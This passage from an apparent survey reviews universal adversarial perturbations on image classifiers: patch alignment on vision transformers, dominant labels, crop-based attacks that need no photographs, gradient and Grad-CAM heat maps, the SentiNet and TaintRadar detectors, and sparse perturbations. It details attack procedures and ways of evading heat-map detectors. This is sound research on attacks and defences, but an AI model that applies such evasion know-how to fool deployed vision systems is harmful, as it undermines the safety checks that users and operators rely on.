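| 16 pixels | 8.43% | 29.15% | 0.31% | 0.46% |
| 32 pixels | 4.26% | 18.19% | 0.48% | 0.56% |

(The unshifted rates come from the main experiment, which may have used different images.)

On DeiT-small, the fooling rate is about 30 times as high after a shift of 16 pixels, the width of one patch, as after a shift of one pixel. Gu and colleagues attribute this to attention, which an intact perturbation can still draw to its new patch, while a misaligned one loses its structure. They call the realigned perturbation highly effective, which is fair for DeiT-tiny but overstates the result for DeiT-small, where the perturbation loses most of its effect. The ResNets don't divide the image into patches, and the perturbation fails on them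 after every shift.

These results are for perturbations that were moved after they were finished. An attack that starts from a misaligned position can adapt to it. When Gu and colleagues placed the perturbation at random, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell only from 61.5% to 47.9%. The attack must have optimised the pattern for its new position, since a finished pattern moved there would almost always have failed.

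In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) found that misalignment gave even less protection. They compared aligned perturbations, which fill one grid square, with misaligned ones, which are centred on a grid corner and cover a quarter of each of four squares. On a normally trained DeiT-S, the aligned perturbations produced a much higher loss, but when the attack could choose the best position, both kinds fooled the network on all 1,000 images. On XCiT-S, the misaligned perturbations were slightly more effective, leaving 4.9% of images correctly classified, compared with 6.7% for the aligned ones. After adversarial training, neither kind had a clear advantage.

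All of those perturbations were image-specific. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, made universal, targeted ones by placing them at a new random position each time during training. They are still confined and plainly visible. Their attack success rates at random positions depended heavily on size:

| Size of the perturbation | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
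|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 pixels | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 × 80 pixels | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

The grid may explain part of the size effect on the two ViT networks, which divide the image into squares 16 pixels wide. Wherever it is placed, a 48-pixel perturbation covers at least four whole squares, a 64-pixel one at least nine and an 80-pixel one at least 16. Larger perturbations also hide more of the photograph, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covering more whole squares.

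Xu and Singh provide the closest evidence for faint perturbations that cover the whole image. They optimised a universal perturbation for a vision transformer over random combinations of small shifts, rotations and other changes. Its fooling rate stayed above 60% in 88.5% of the sampled cases. A universal perturbation for a vision transformer can therefore tolerate some misalignment, at least for shifts of up to two pixels, if it is optimised to do so.

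No one appears to have published a full translation map for an ordinary universal perturbation on a vision transformer. Gu's results suggest that the perturbation's success rate would peak at shifts of 16, 32 and 48 pixels and drop in between.

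## Untargeted perturbations and the labels of their regions

Park and colleagues used targeted perturbations in both the patch test and the translation test, but they suggest that untargeted ones may have similar properties because they also tend to move most images to a single label. Later work mostly confirms that tendency but doesn't establish whether an untargeted perturbation's effect comes from a few regions. The closest published observation is that a network gives different labels to different crops of an untargeted perturbation, and a crop's label is a poor guide to how much that region helps the attack.

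### Dominant labels

To see which labels GoogLeNet gave to images after an untargeted perturbation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with one point per label. An arrow from one label to another means that the perturbation moved most images of the first class to the second label. The graph split into separate clusters, and most of the arrows in each cluster pointed to a single dominant label. The researchers hypothesised that the dominant labels occupy large regions in the space of possible images.

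Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, give reasons to doubt this. Their perturbation for VGG16 changed the labels of 97.4% of ImageNet's validation images, and the network labelled 90.1% of all the images "brain coral". If images received each label in proportion to the space it occupies, "brain coral" would fill about nine tenths of the space, and random noise would usually lead there too. Random noise changed 42.7% of the labels, but only 50 of the 50,000 perturbed images ended up as "brain coral", no more than the number of brain coral photographs in the set.

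The dominant label also depends on the images used to compute the perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues used photographs from a single class, repeated runs mostly produced the same dominant label. Switching to another class produced a different one, even though the network and its regions stayed the same. This rules out only the simplest version of the hypothesis, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues never claimed that the shares would be proportional.

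Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured the concentration of labels on nine networks. Their untargeted attack makes the features just before the network's last layer as different as possible from those of the clean photograph. In all nine networks, the most common label after the attack was the one that the network gave to the perturbation alone:

| Network | Most common label | Share of images | Share for the five most common labels |
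|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Pillow | 35.18% | 60.64% |
| GoogLeNet | Brain coral | 82.15% | 84.49% |
| VGG16 | Brain coral | 93.32% | 95.95% |
| VGG19 | Brain coral | 93.45% | 94.78% |
| ResNet-50 | Bubble | 51.24% | 91.64% |
| ResNet-152 | Theatre curtain | 86.42% | 93.16% |
| DeiT-Ti | Spider web | 78.10% | 83.29% |
| DeiT-S | Strainer | 63.79% | 74.12% |
| DeiT-B | Umbrella | 79.32% | 81.09% |

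(The paper identifies the labels by number, and the names here follow ImageNet's standard numbering.)

The comparison with targeted attacks therefore works well for the VGG networks but badly for AlexNet, where almost two thirds of the images get other labels. Several of the dominant labels describe things with a fine, repetitive texture. A texture can fill a whole perturbation, so the effect of an untargeted perturbation may be less concentrated in a few places than that of a "bird" perturbation.

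"Brain coral" also seems to be an unusually easy target. Ye and colleagues' targeted perturbations for VGG16 moved 93.73% of images to "brain coral", but only between 72.67% and 83.67% to each of ten randomly chosen labels. An untargeted attack may end up at a label simply because it is easy to reach.

### How the perturbation takes over

Zhang and colleagues attribute dominant labels to the network's response to the perturbation alone. They compared the logits for the perturbation with the average logits for all the perturbed images, and the highest-ranked labels matched almost exactly. This result agrees with the logit correlations for single photographs in the earlier section on recognisable features.

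They also traced the effect through the layers of VGG16:

1. Run the network on a photograph x, on the perturbation δ, and on their sum x + δ.
2. At each layer, average every channel over all positions in the image. This gives one list of numbers per input.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the list for x + δ and each of the other two. For lists a and b, this is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖).

Across 100 random photographs, the combined image's response was closer to the photograph's in the first few layers but much closer to the perturbation's in most later layers. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison at the logits while the attack was optimising the perturbation. The similarity to the perturbation and the fooling rate rose together.

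The attack's loss only pushes the logits of the perturbed photograph away from those of the clean one, and has no term for this dominance. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that directly increases the similarity between the logits of x + δ and those of δ, but it did worse on four of five networks. On ResNet-152, its fooling rate was 80.2%, compared with 90.2% for the original loss.

More recent evidence comes from targeted perturbations. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) converted each layer's activations into probabilities and calculated their entropy, which is low when a few units account for most of the activity. In the deep layers, perturbed images had much lower entropy than clean ones, close to that of the perturbation alone. Two inputs can have equal entropy while activating different units, so entropy is weaker evidence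 than cosine similarity that the perturbation dominates.

Neither analysis shows where in the perturbation the effect arises. Zhang and colleagues average each channel over all positions, which removes information about where a response occurred. Sun and colleagues reduce each layer to one number.

Whether a universal perturbation fools the classifier also depends on the photograph. One of Zhang's perturbations for VGG16 left the labels of 1,282 of the 50,000 images unchanged, and another left 1,307 unchanged. The two groups shared 1,028 images, but would have shared only about 34 if the failures were independent. The resistant photographs tended to contain strong edges or repetitive patterns. A comparison of a perturbation's regions should therefore use the same photographs for every region.

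### Training on crops of the perturbation

If a perturbation acts on the network like an image, its parts may have labels of their own. Lee and colleagues show an untargeted perturbation for DenseNet-121 that the network classifies as "safe" (the kind with a lock). The network classifies cropped and enlarged parts of this perturbation as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". In the same figure, crops of an ordinary photograph also receive different labels from the whole photograph.

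Lee and colleagues use these crops to attack a network without any photographs. Earlier methods of this kind added the perturbation to random noise and adjusted it to produce abnormally large activations. The new method replaces most of the noise with pieces of the unfinished perturbation. One update goes like this:

1. Add random noise to the current perturbation δ.
2. Cut out ten random regions of the result and enlarge each to full image size. These crops, x₁ to x₁₀, stand in for photographs.
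3. Add the whole of δ to each crop.
4. Apply a random transformation T to each one: a small rotation, a change of scale, or a shuffle of its four quarters.
5. Run the results through the network and calculate the loss.
6. Adjust δ to lower the loss, then clip every pixel change to at most 10/255.

The loss, averaged over the random noise, is

−Σₙ Σᵢ log( wₙ · ‖Aᵢ(T(xₙ + δ))‖₂ )

where Aᵢ is the list of activations in convolutional layer i. Lowering the loss makes the activations larger, which disturbs the features that the network needs for classification. The weight wₙ is meant to give priority to crops that δ has hardly affected. It is the reciprocal of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much adding δ changes the network's output probabilities. (A constant weight inside a logarithm has no effect on the gradient, so the code may apply the weights differently from the printed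 formula.)

The crops should help because plain noise contains few of the features that a network responds to in photographs. A perturbation optimised on noise doesn't have to override such features, and neither did the sea lion pattern, which was computed on white images. Enlarged crops contain these features, so a perturbation optimised on them has to override them. The loss doesn't use the crops' labels, such as "puck".

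### How well the crops work

Lee and colleagues compare fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set with those of earlier attacks that need no photographs. The strongest of these are AT-UAP-U, TRM-UAP and Cosine-UAP, the last of which is Zhang's method trained on artificial images:

| Network | Crops (Lee and colleagues) | AT-UAP-U | TRM-UAP | Cosine-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.77% | 96.66% | 93.53% | 91.07% |
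| VGG16 | 96.26% | 94.50% | 94.30% | 89.48% |
| VGG19 | 94.65% | 92.85% | 91.35% | 86.81% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.65% | 73.15% | 67.46% | 65.35% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.43% | 82.60% | 85.32% | 87.57% |
| Average | 89.95% | 87.95% | 86.39% | 84.05% |

On ResNet-152, the crop-based method beats the best earlier result by 12.5 percentage points. It loses to AT-UAP-U and TRM-UAP on AlexNet, and to all three earlier methods on GoogLeNet. Its average over the five networks is higher only because of ResNet-152. On the other four, it averages 91.03% and AT-UAP-U averages 91.65%.

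The advantage is clearer on networks that the perturbation wasn't computed on. Perturbations computed on ResNet-152 have an average fooling rate of 79.28% across the five networks, compared with 65.81% for TRM-UAP. The method largely fails on DeiT3, a vision transformer, where even perturbations computed on that network have a fooling rate of 9.54%. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the method was designed for convolutional networks.

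They also compared crops directly with plain noise, using ten samples per update for both. The charts, which have no printed values, show higher fooling rates with the crops, though the difference is small on AlexNet. Random transformations lowered the fooling rate for noise but raised it for crops. The crops therefore seem to contain something useful that the noise lacks.

The effect of enlarged crops may not come from class features, because enlarging a crop also makes it smoother and changes the scale of its texture. Zhang and colleagues had already found that artificial jigsaw images, which are locally smooth and mix several scales, raised the average fooling rate on five networks to 84.08%, from 67.9% with Gaussian noise. These images were not made to resemble any class. Enlarged crops of plain noise, or of an unrelated texture with similar smoothness, would be a better control, but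 Lee and colleagues don't report one.

### What a crop's label measures

The labels "brain coral", "puck" and "slot" don't reliably show what each region does in the attack, because the network gave them to enlarged pieces of the pattern, and enlargement alone can change the network's response. Enlarging a 56-pixel crop to 224 pixels makes every stripe in it four times as wide. Zhang and colleagues tested a perturbation for VGG16 at other input sizes, and its fooling rate fell from 89.48% at 224 pixels to between 54.13% and 64.81% at 112, 168, 280 and 336 pixels. That test also changed the size of the photographs, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an enlarged region acts like the original.

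During training, the crops also contain random noise, so the network labels a mixture of pattern and noise. The crops contain no photograph to compete with the pattern. The network labels the whole perturbation "safe", so whatever made it label one crop "puck" does not determine the label when the other regions are present. In its original place, the "puck" region might help move photographs to "safe", hinder this, or have little effect.

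Lee and colleagues call the crops "semantic samples", where "semantic" refers to the network's predictions. They didn't ask people what the crops show, and a crop that the network labels "puck" may look nothing like a puck. Park, by contrast, uses the word for regions in which a person can recognise the target class.

The example also covers only one perturbation and three labels. Lee and colleagues took it from iteration 900 of a run of up to 10,000, and they report that the patterns are more diverse early in training, so a finished perturbation might have fewer different labels. We can't tell how typical the variety is without counts over many crops and several finished perturbations.

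### Replacing the centre and repeating a texture

*Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* describes an experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of location. An untargeted perturbation for ResNet-50 had a fooling rate of 80.3%, and the network labelled the perturbation itself as coral. The researchers saw clear coral patterns in its four corners but not in its centre. Pasting a copy of the top left quarter over the centre raised the fooling rate to 81.1%. Filling the centre with four copies of a smaller piece instead raised it to 84.3%, so the modified perturbation fooled about 2,000 more of the 50,000 validation images than the original did.

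The original centre was therefore replaceable, at least in this hand-made example. Park and colleagues found the opposite for targeted ℓ∞ perturbations, which became less successful when copies of the best patches replaced the weak ones. The two tests used different networks and measures of success, so their results don't contradict each other. The replacement test doesn't show how much the original centre contributed. Measuring that would require leaving the centre empty.

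The researchers then optimised a single tile and repeated it across the image. On ResNet-50, 64 identical tiles of 28 by 28 pixels achieved a fooling rate of 92.73%, compared with 80.30% for an ordinary perturbation. Because all the tiles have the same content, an effective untargeted perturbation doesn't need a few special regions.

An ordinary attack could have found the same tiled pattern, because its regions can be identical. Its optimisation, which used 1,000 training images, must therefore have missed a better solution. Some of the unevenness in untargeted perturbations may come from imperfect optimisation rather than from any benefit of concentrating the effect.

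Repeating smaller tiles weakened targeted perturbations much more than untargeted ones. With 256 tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, the untargeted fooling rate on ResNet-50 was still 78.47%. For a perturbation targeting "pineapple" on the same network, the attack success rate was 42.77% with four tiles but only 1.19% with 256. Small textures may be enough to make the network misclassify an image, while a chosen label often seems to need larger shapes. If so, Park's results for targeted perturbations may not apply to untargeted ones.

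### Scoring each region in place

The missing experiment is a version of the patch test for untargeted perturbations. It would leave each region R of a finished perturbation at its original size and position and score it by fooling rate:

F(R) = P( C(x + m_R·δ) ≠ C(x) )

As before, C(x) is the predicted label and m_R keeps only R. The fooling rate F(R) could be misleading alone, because random noise also changes many labels. We should therefore also record the share of photographs that R moves to the dominant label of the whole perturbation, leaving out those that already had it. Invented results for two regions show why both measures are useful:

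| Pattern added to the photographs | Fooling rate | Moved to the dominant label |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 40% | 30% |
| Region B | 40% | 0.2% |
| Random noise of the same norm, in B's position | 38% | 0.1% |

Both regions have the same fooling rate, but region B barely improves on noise. Region A produces much of the whole perturbation's shift to the dominant label.

The same runs would show whether a region's crop label predicts its effect in place. A "puck" label, for example, predicts well if the region moves photographs to "puck", and poorly if it moves them to "safe" or scatters them over many labels. Testing 64 regions and 64 matching noise patterns on 5,000 photographs would take 640,000 runs of the network. Removing each region in turn would also reveal effects that regions have jointly.

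No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored the regions of a finished untargeted perturbation this way. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the idea of repeated local textures to models that process both images and text. *Semantic Router* (2025) describes universal perturbations confined to a frame around the image. In one test with eight targets, widening the frame from four to eight pixels raised the attack success rate from 22% to 56%. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025), the success rate of projected gradient descent fell from 100% to 36% when a mask confined the attack to a quarter of its original extent. In both experiments, the researchers fixed the available area before optimising the perturbation, so the results show how much space an attack needs, but not which parts of a perturbation are effective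 when it can use the whole image.

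## Heat maps and perturbations whose location is known

When researchers confine a perturbation to a small area, they know in advance which pixels cause the error. Confined perturbations are therefore a good test for heat maps, which colour an image according to how much each part supposedly influenced the prediction. A reliable heat map would be an alternative to scoring patches that takes one pass forward and back through the network instead of thousands of runs. In 2018, one group found that gradients rarely highlighted the responsible area, and another built a successful detector on Grad-CAM, a different kind of heat map.

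### Gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, describe the simplest heat map, often called a saliency map. To make one for a given label:

1. Run the network on the image and take the label's logit.
2. Compute the derivative of that logit with respect to every pixel value.
3. For each pixel, display the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels as brightness.

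The method treats the network as approximately linear near the image. If wᵢ is the derivative of the logit with respect to pixel value i, then changing each value by δᵢ raises the logit by about the sum of wᵢδᵢ. A small further change to a bright pixel would therefore alter the logit a lot. But a change that an attacker has already made contributes wᵢδᵢ, and the map leaves out δᵢ.

Suppose a confined perturbation makes the network classify a photograph of a dog as "toaster", and that the perturbation and the dog each occupy one pixel. If the perturbation changes its pixel by 12 units and the derivative there is 0.5, it adds 6 points to the "toaster" logit. If the derivative at the dog is 2, the dog appears four times as bright in a gradient heat map, even though nobody changed it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still describes pixels with large gradients as those the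 network is "looking at", which blurs the distinction between how sensitive the logit is to a pixel and how much the perturbation of that pixel changed the logit.

Researchers who have the perturbation can avoid the problem by adding up wᵢδᵢ over each region. The sum estimates the region's effect on the logit, although the linear approximation may be poor when the changes are large. A defender who has only the perturbed image can't do this because they don't know δ.

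### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. This layer has many channels, and each channel is a coarse grid of activations that records how strongly the network responds to some feature at each position. The method goes like this:

1. Choose a label and compute the derivative of its logit with respect to every activation in the layer.
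2. Average the derivatives over each channel's grid. This gives one weight αₖ for channel k.
3. Multiply each channel's activations Aᵏ by its weight, and add the channels together at each position.
4. Set negative totals to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

The result is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ) at each position. Because the second step averages over positions, the gradient determines only the channel weights, and the location comes entirely from the activations. If a channel has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 8 under the perturbation but 1 over the dog, it adds 4 to the map at the perturbation and 0.5 at the dog. This holds even if the logit is no more sensitive to changes at one place than at the other.

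Grad-CAM maps are coarse. For VGG-16, each map is a 14-by-14 grid, so each cell corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel square of a 224-by-224-pixel image. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps.

They also compared several kinds of heat map with an occlusion test, in which they covered parts of an image and measured how much the network's score changed. Across 2,510 images, the average rank correlation with the occlusion results was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for a refined gradient map. Even the higher correlation is low, so heat maps are a weak substitute for covering a region and measuring the effect.

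### Noise that gradients rarely point to

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) attacked an Inception v3 network with 42-by-42-pixel squares of noise in images 299 pixels wide. Each square replaces about 2% of the image and is placed to avoid the main object. When they computed the noise for one image and one position, moving it by a single pixel restored the original label. To make the noise universal, they used a random image and a random position for every update. They made universal noise for 14 target labels in two versions, one with ordinary pixel values and one that allows values beyond the range of any real image.

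On 100 new images, with the noise in the bottom right corner, the unrestricted version produced the target label 89% of the time and the ordinary version 74.1%. Many of the squares contain fur, eyes or the overall shape of the target, and some look like a miniature of it. So, at least in the researchers' judgement, recognisable class features also appear in small, plainly visible perturbations.

Karmon and colleagues then tested whether gradients would lead back to the noise. They took each misclassified image and adjusted all of its pixels in small gradient steps, either towards the original label or away from the target. They added up the absolute adjustments at each pixel, found the most heavily adjusted 42-by-42 square, and checked whether it overlapped the noise. They ranked the squares both by their largest adjustment and by their total adjustment. The table gives the share of 1,400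 cases with an overlap:

| Noise | Direction of the adjustments | Ranked by largest adjustment | Ranked by total adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted values | Towards the original label | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Unrestricted values | Away from the target | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Ordinary values | Towards the original label | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary values | Away from the target | 0.7% | 5.2% |

The paper gives no chance level, but if every position is equally likely, a random square overlaps one in the corner about 2.7% of the time. Six of the eight results are below that level, and the other two are about double that level. Results below chance aren't surprising, because gradients are usually concentrated on the main object, which is rarely in a corner.

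The researchers conclude that the network may fail to locate the noise. However, their test finds the easiest way to repair the prediction, which can differ from what caused the error. For a sports car that the network had labelled "iPod", the adjustments strengthened the front of the car and left the noise almost unchanged. The test also counts only the most adjusted square. In some published examples, much of the adjustment falls inside the noise, but even more falls elsewhere.

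The optimisation may also make the noise harder to locate with gradients. At a maximum of the attacker's objective, the derivative with respect to every freely adjustable pixel is zero, so small changes to those pixels have almost no effect. In ordinary noise, many pixels may be at the darkest or brightest value, where the derivative can remain large. This would fit the higher overlap for ordinary noise in the last column. It is only a partial explanation, since the researchers stopped each run once the target's probability had stayed above 90% for 30 updates, possibly well short of a maximum.

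### A detector based on Grad-CAM

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (*SentiNet*, 2018) used Grad-CAM to detect universal perturbations confined to part of an image. In their most relevant test, they placed a universal "toaster" perturbation at random positions in 400 photographs, covering about 25% of each. An ordinary VGG-16 trained on ImageNet labeled 338 of them "toaster".

SentiNet starts with the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label, "toaster", and keeps every position with at least 15% of the maximum value. This region can include harmless objects as well as the perturbation, so SentiNet cuts the image into segments, has the network label each one, and selects the two most confident labels other than "toaster". It then subtracts the Grad-CAM regions for those labels from the "toaster" region, which gives several candidate regions for the next step.

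The complete detector caught 333 of the 338 successful attacks, or 98.5%, and raised false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. These rates depend on both steps, so they don't directly measure how accurately Grad-CAM finds the perturbation. The closest to a direct measure is that, in images with two copies of the perturbation, the selected regions covered substantial parts of both copies 97.4% of the time.

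Chou and colleagues also tried to make perturbations that fool the network without being highlighted in the Grad-CAM heat map. Even with the best balance between these aims, they achieved both in only about 10% of cases. Keeping the heat map away from the perturbation usually made the attack less effective.

### Why the two findings differ

The type of map is probably the main reason. A finished perturbation can cause strong activations in the last layer even when further changes to its pixels make little difference. Grad-CAM would then highlight the perturbation, but a gradient map would not.

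Size also favours SentiNet. On a 14-by-14 grid, a perturbation covering 25% of the image fills about 49 cells, while one covering 2% fills about four. Visibility is a less likely reason, since both kinds are plainly visible.

The training objectives differ too. Karmon and colleagues raised the target's logit and lowered that of the strongest competing label. A Grad-CAM map for the target doesn't show how the noise suppresses other labels, so it might miss part of the noise's effect. The "toaster" perturbation comes from work on printed attacks that must survive changes in scale and rotation, which may require a stronger response from the network. The two studies also used different networks and criteria. SentiNet keeps every strongly highlighted area and then tests it, whereas Karmon and colleagues accept only the top square.

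An early defence complicates this explanation. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) describes a 2018 method called digital watermarking, which finds dense clusters of large gradients and masks them. In the method's original tests, VGG19 still classified 63% of images correctly under untargeted attacks with 42-by-42-pixel noise. Gradient maps can therefore be useful even for squares as small as LaVAN's, at least on another network and when the defence looks for dense clusters instead of a single maximum. Applying both kinds of map to both perturbations on the same network would show how much the choice of map matters.

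### Pasting the suspected region onto other images

SentiNet's second step tests whether a highlighted region can change the label of other images:

1. Cut the region out of the suspect image and paste it in the same place on 100 clean images.
2. Count how many of them the network now gives the suspect label, such as "toaster".
3. Fill the same area of the clean images with an inert pattern, such as random noise, and record the network's average confidence.
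4. Compare the two numbers with those for regions from clean images, and flag the suspect image if they are unusual.

The inert pattern is a control for covering things up. A large region may cause errors simply because it hides the object in the clean image. Invented results show how the two numbers work together:

| Region | Images labelled "toaster" after pasting | Average confidence with the inert pattern |
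|---|---|---|
| Confined perturbation | 90 of 100 | 85% |
| Small part of a real toaster | 5 of 100 | 85% |
| Real toaster filling most of the image | 90 of 100 | 20% |

The first region is suspicious because it changes most labels while leaving enough of each image visible for a confident prediction. The real toaster in the last row changes just as many labels, but any object of that size would hide most of the image.

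The count is close to an isolated patch score. Let x′ be a clean test image, x + δ the suspect image, t the suspect label, and m_R the mask for region R. The two tests count how often these conditions hold:

- Isolated patch score: C(x′ + m_R·δ) = t
- SentiNet: C((1 − m_R)·x′ + m_R·(x + δ)) = t

SentiNet has only the suspect image, not the separate perturbation, so it replaces part of each test image with a region of the suspect image instead of adding the perturbation. That region also contains part of the original photograph. SentiNet's inert pattern serves much the same purpose as a noise control, which Park's test lacks.

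Because the region has to work on other images, the test detects universality more than harmfulness. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, reproduced SentiNet and tested it on "toaster" perturbations computed from different numbers of photographs. The table gives the share of successful attacks that it detected, with the perturbation in the bottom right corner:

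| Size setting | 1 photograph | 4 photographs | 16 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.3% | 78.4% | 87.9% |
| 0.3 | 81.3% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 57.3% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

At every size, SentiNet detected perturbations more often when they were computed from more photographs. It flagged only 0.72% of 978 successful attacks that used adversarial eyeglasses, which make a face recognition network mistake one particular person for another. It missed the rest because the glasses had almost no effect on other faces.

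### Faint perturbations over the whole image

The same procedure doesn't work for a faint perturbation that covers the whole image, because cutting out a region also takes the photograph beneath the perturbation. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the pasted region would consist almost entirely of ordinary photograph, and its effect on a test image could come from either the photograph or the perturbation.

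The size of the highlighted region is another problem. If it covers the whole image, pasting it turns all 100 test images into copies of the suspect image, which get the suspect label whatever caused it. The inert pattern would cover each test image completely, so the network's confidence would probably be low, as with a large harmless object. If the region covers only part of the image, pasting it leaves out the rest of the perturbation, which may be needed for the attack to work. Chou and colleagues found that the detector weakened as confined perturbations grew. Those covering more than 35% of the image could escape detection when made partly transparent, while still succeeding 90% of the time.

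A perturbation over the whole image can also control the heat map. Chou and colleagues computed one that produced a map visually identical to that of the "toaster" perturbation, although the highlighted corner did not contain that perturbation. They excluded such attacks from the scope of their detector.

Selvaraju and colleagues added a faint image-specific perturbation to a photograph of a dog and a cat, and VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with over 99.99% probability. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat labels still highlighted the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore describe Grad-CAM as robust to adversarial noise. These maps show that the network still responded to the animals, but only a map for "airliner" could help locate the source of the error.

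A universal perturbation would allow a better test because it stays the same while the photographs change. Averaging the target's Grad-CAM maps over many photographs should blur out the individual objects and leave whatever the perturbation consistently adds. Researchers could then compare the averaged map with the isolated patch scores.

### How the early detectors have fared

Heat maps also highlight real objects in clean images, and a defence that masks those objects makes the classifier less accurate. In tests reported in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), digital watermarking, one such defence, lowered accuracy on clean images by 22.8%. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* then showed that attackers could easily break both this defence and gradient smoothing by including the defence in their optimisation.

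The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that saliency often clusters densely around confined perturbations, but that defences using saliency maps depend heavily on the quality of the map. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) says saliency-based detection is inaccurate in some cases. Its method locates the suspicious region, then fills it in using the surrounding image.

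Li and colleagues kept the heat map but replaced the pasting test. Their detector, TaintRadar, covers the suspected region and measures how far the predicted label falls in the network's ranking. Covering the region removes the perturbation, so the test doesn't depend on the perturbation working on other images. TaintRadar detected 73.4% of the eyeglasses attacks, with false alarms on 5.5% of clean faces. Against "toaster"-style perturbations designed to evade it, TaintRadar detected 91.8% of the universal ones and 68.4% of those aimed at a single original label.

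These results are for visible perturbations. In 2025, *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* still listed the effect of faint, localised noise on existing defences as an open question.

### How small an area can be enough

LaVAN needs about 2% of the image, in one square. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) instead limits the number of pixels that an untargeted universal perturbation can change, which need not be adjacent. Changing 5% of the pixels gave fooling rates between 15.2% and 94.8% on nine networks, and above 50% on six of them. Computing the perturbations used only 256 images.

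These perturbations are sparse, but most of them aren't concentrated in one region. The changed pixels are scattered across the image, and grouping them into larger blocks usually reduces the fooling rate:

| Network | Single pixels | 4 × 4 blocks | 8 × 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 89.1% | 78.5% | 64.8% |
| ResNet152 | 89.5% | 94.8% | 76.8% |
| ViT base | 52.5% | 15.4% | 14.5% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2% | 13.1% | 13.3% |

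On the vision transformer, the changed pixels form a nearly regular grid along the borders between the network's input squares. Their positions seem to depend more on how the network divides the image than on the shape of any class.

The sparse perturbations also change each pixel they alter far more than faint ones do. Kuvshinova and colleagues let them change a pixel by up to the full range, but limited the dense perturbations in their comparison to 10/255. Changing 5% of the pixels by the full range takes about 33 times the energy of changing all of them by 10/255, before any clipping to valid pixel values.

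On four networks, perturbing less than 1% of the pixels was enough to match the dense perturbations, but the dense perturbations were weak. The one for ResNet152 had a fooling rate of only 35.9%, far below that of the 2016 algorithm, which had the same limit but many more training images. Changing random pixels by the same amount would be a good control, since strong speckle may change many labels without any optimisation.

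Image-specific attacks show a similar trade-off between area and strength. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* tested three methods on 50 ImageNet photographs with Inception v3, and confined the changes to a central area. When that area shrank to a quarter of the image, the Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded on 72% of the photographs, down from 82% with the whole image available. Projected gradient descent fell much further, as described earlier, and needed about 24 times as many steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on each pixel, and its average change per available pixel rose by about 58%, compared with about 19% for projected gradient descent. The extra strength probably explains much of the difference. (The reported range of pixel changes for projected gradient descent almost quadrupled, although the stated settings should let it double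 at most, so the limit may not have worked as described.)

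## What the effective regions exploit in the classifier

Patch tests and heat maps can show where a perturbation works, but not why the classifier responds to it. One influential explanation is that classifiers rely on faint patterns that help predict the label, and that attacks add or alter these patterns. Universal perturbations only partly fit this explanation. People can recognise the target class in them more easily than in image-specific perturbations, but a new network learns much less from them.

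### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and that each feature f has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. Then:

- f is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] is above zero.
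- f is robust if it stays useful when an attacker does their worst to every image, so that E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] is above zero.
- f is non-robust if it is useful but not robust.

A simple linear feature shows how two equally useful features can differ. Let f(x) = (w·x)/σ, where w is a pattern of norm 1 and σ is the standard deviation of w·x over the photographs, after subtracting the average photograph. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, an attacker can lower y·f(x) by at most ε/σ. With ε = 6.0, two invented features compare as follows:

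| σ | Usefulness on clean images | Largest loss (6.0/σ) | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

A small perturbation has little effect on a feature that varies widely between photographs, but it can reverse the link between a feature and the label if that feature varies very little. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness on clean images, so it doesn't favor the features that vary widely.

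### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether attacks use such features by training a new network on perturbed images:

1. Take a training photograph, perhaps of a dog, and pick a target label at random, perhaps "bird".
2. Compute an image-specific perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the photograph as "bird", and add it.
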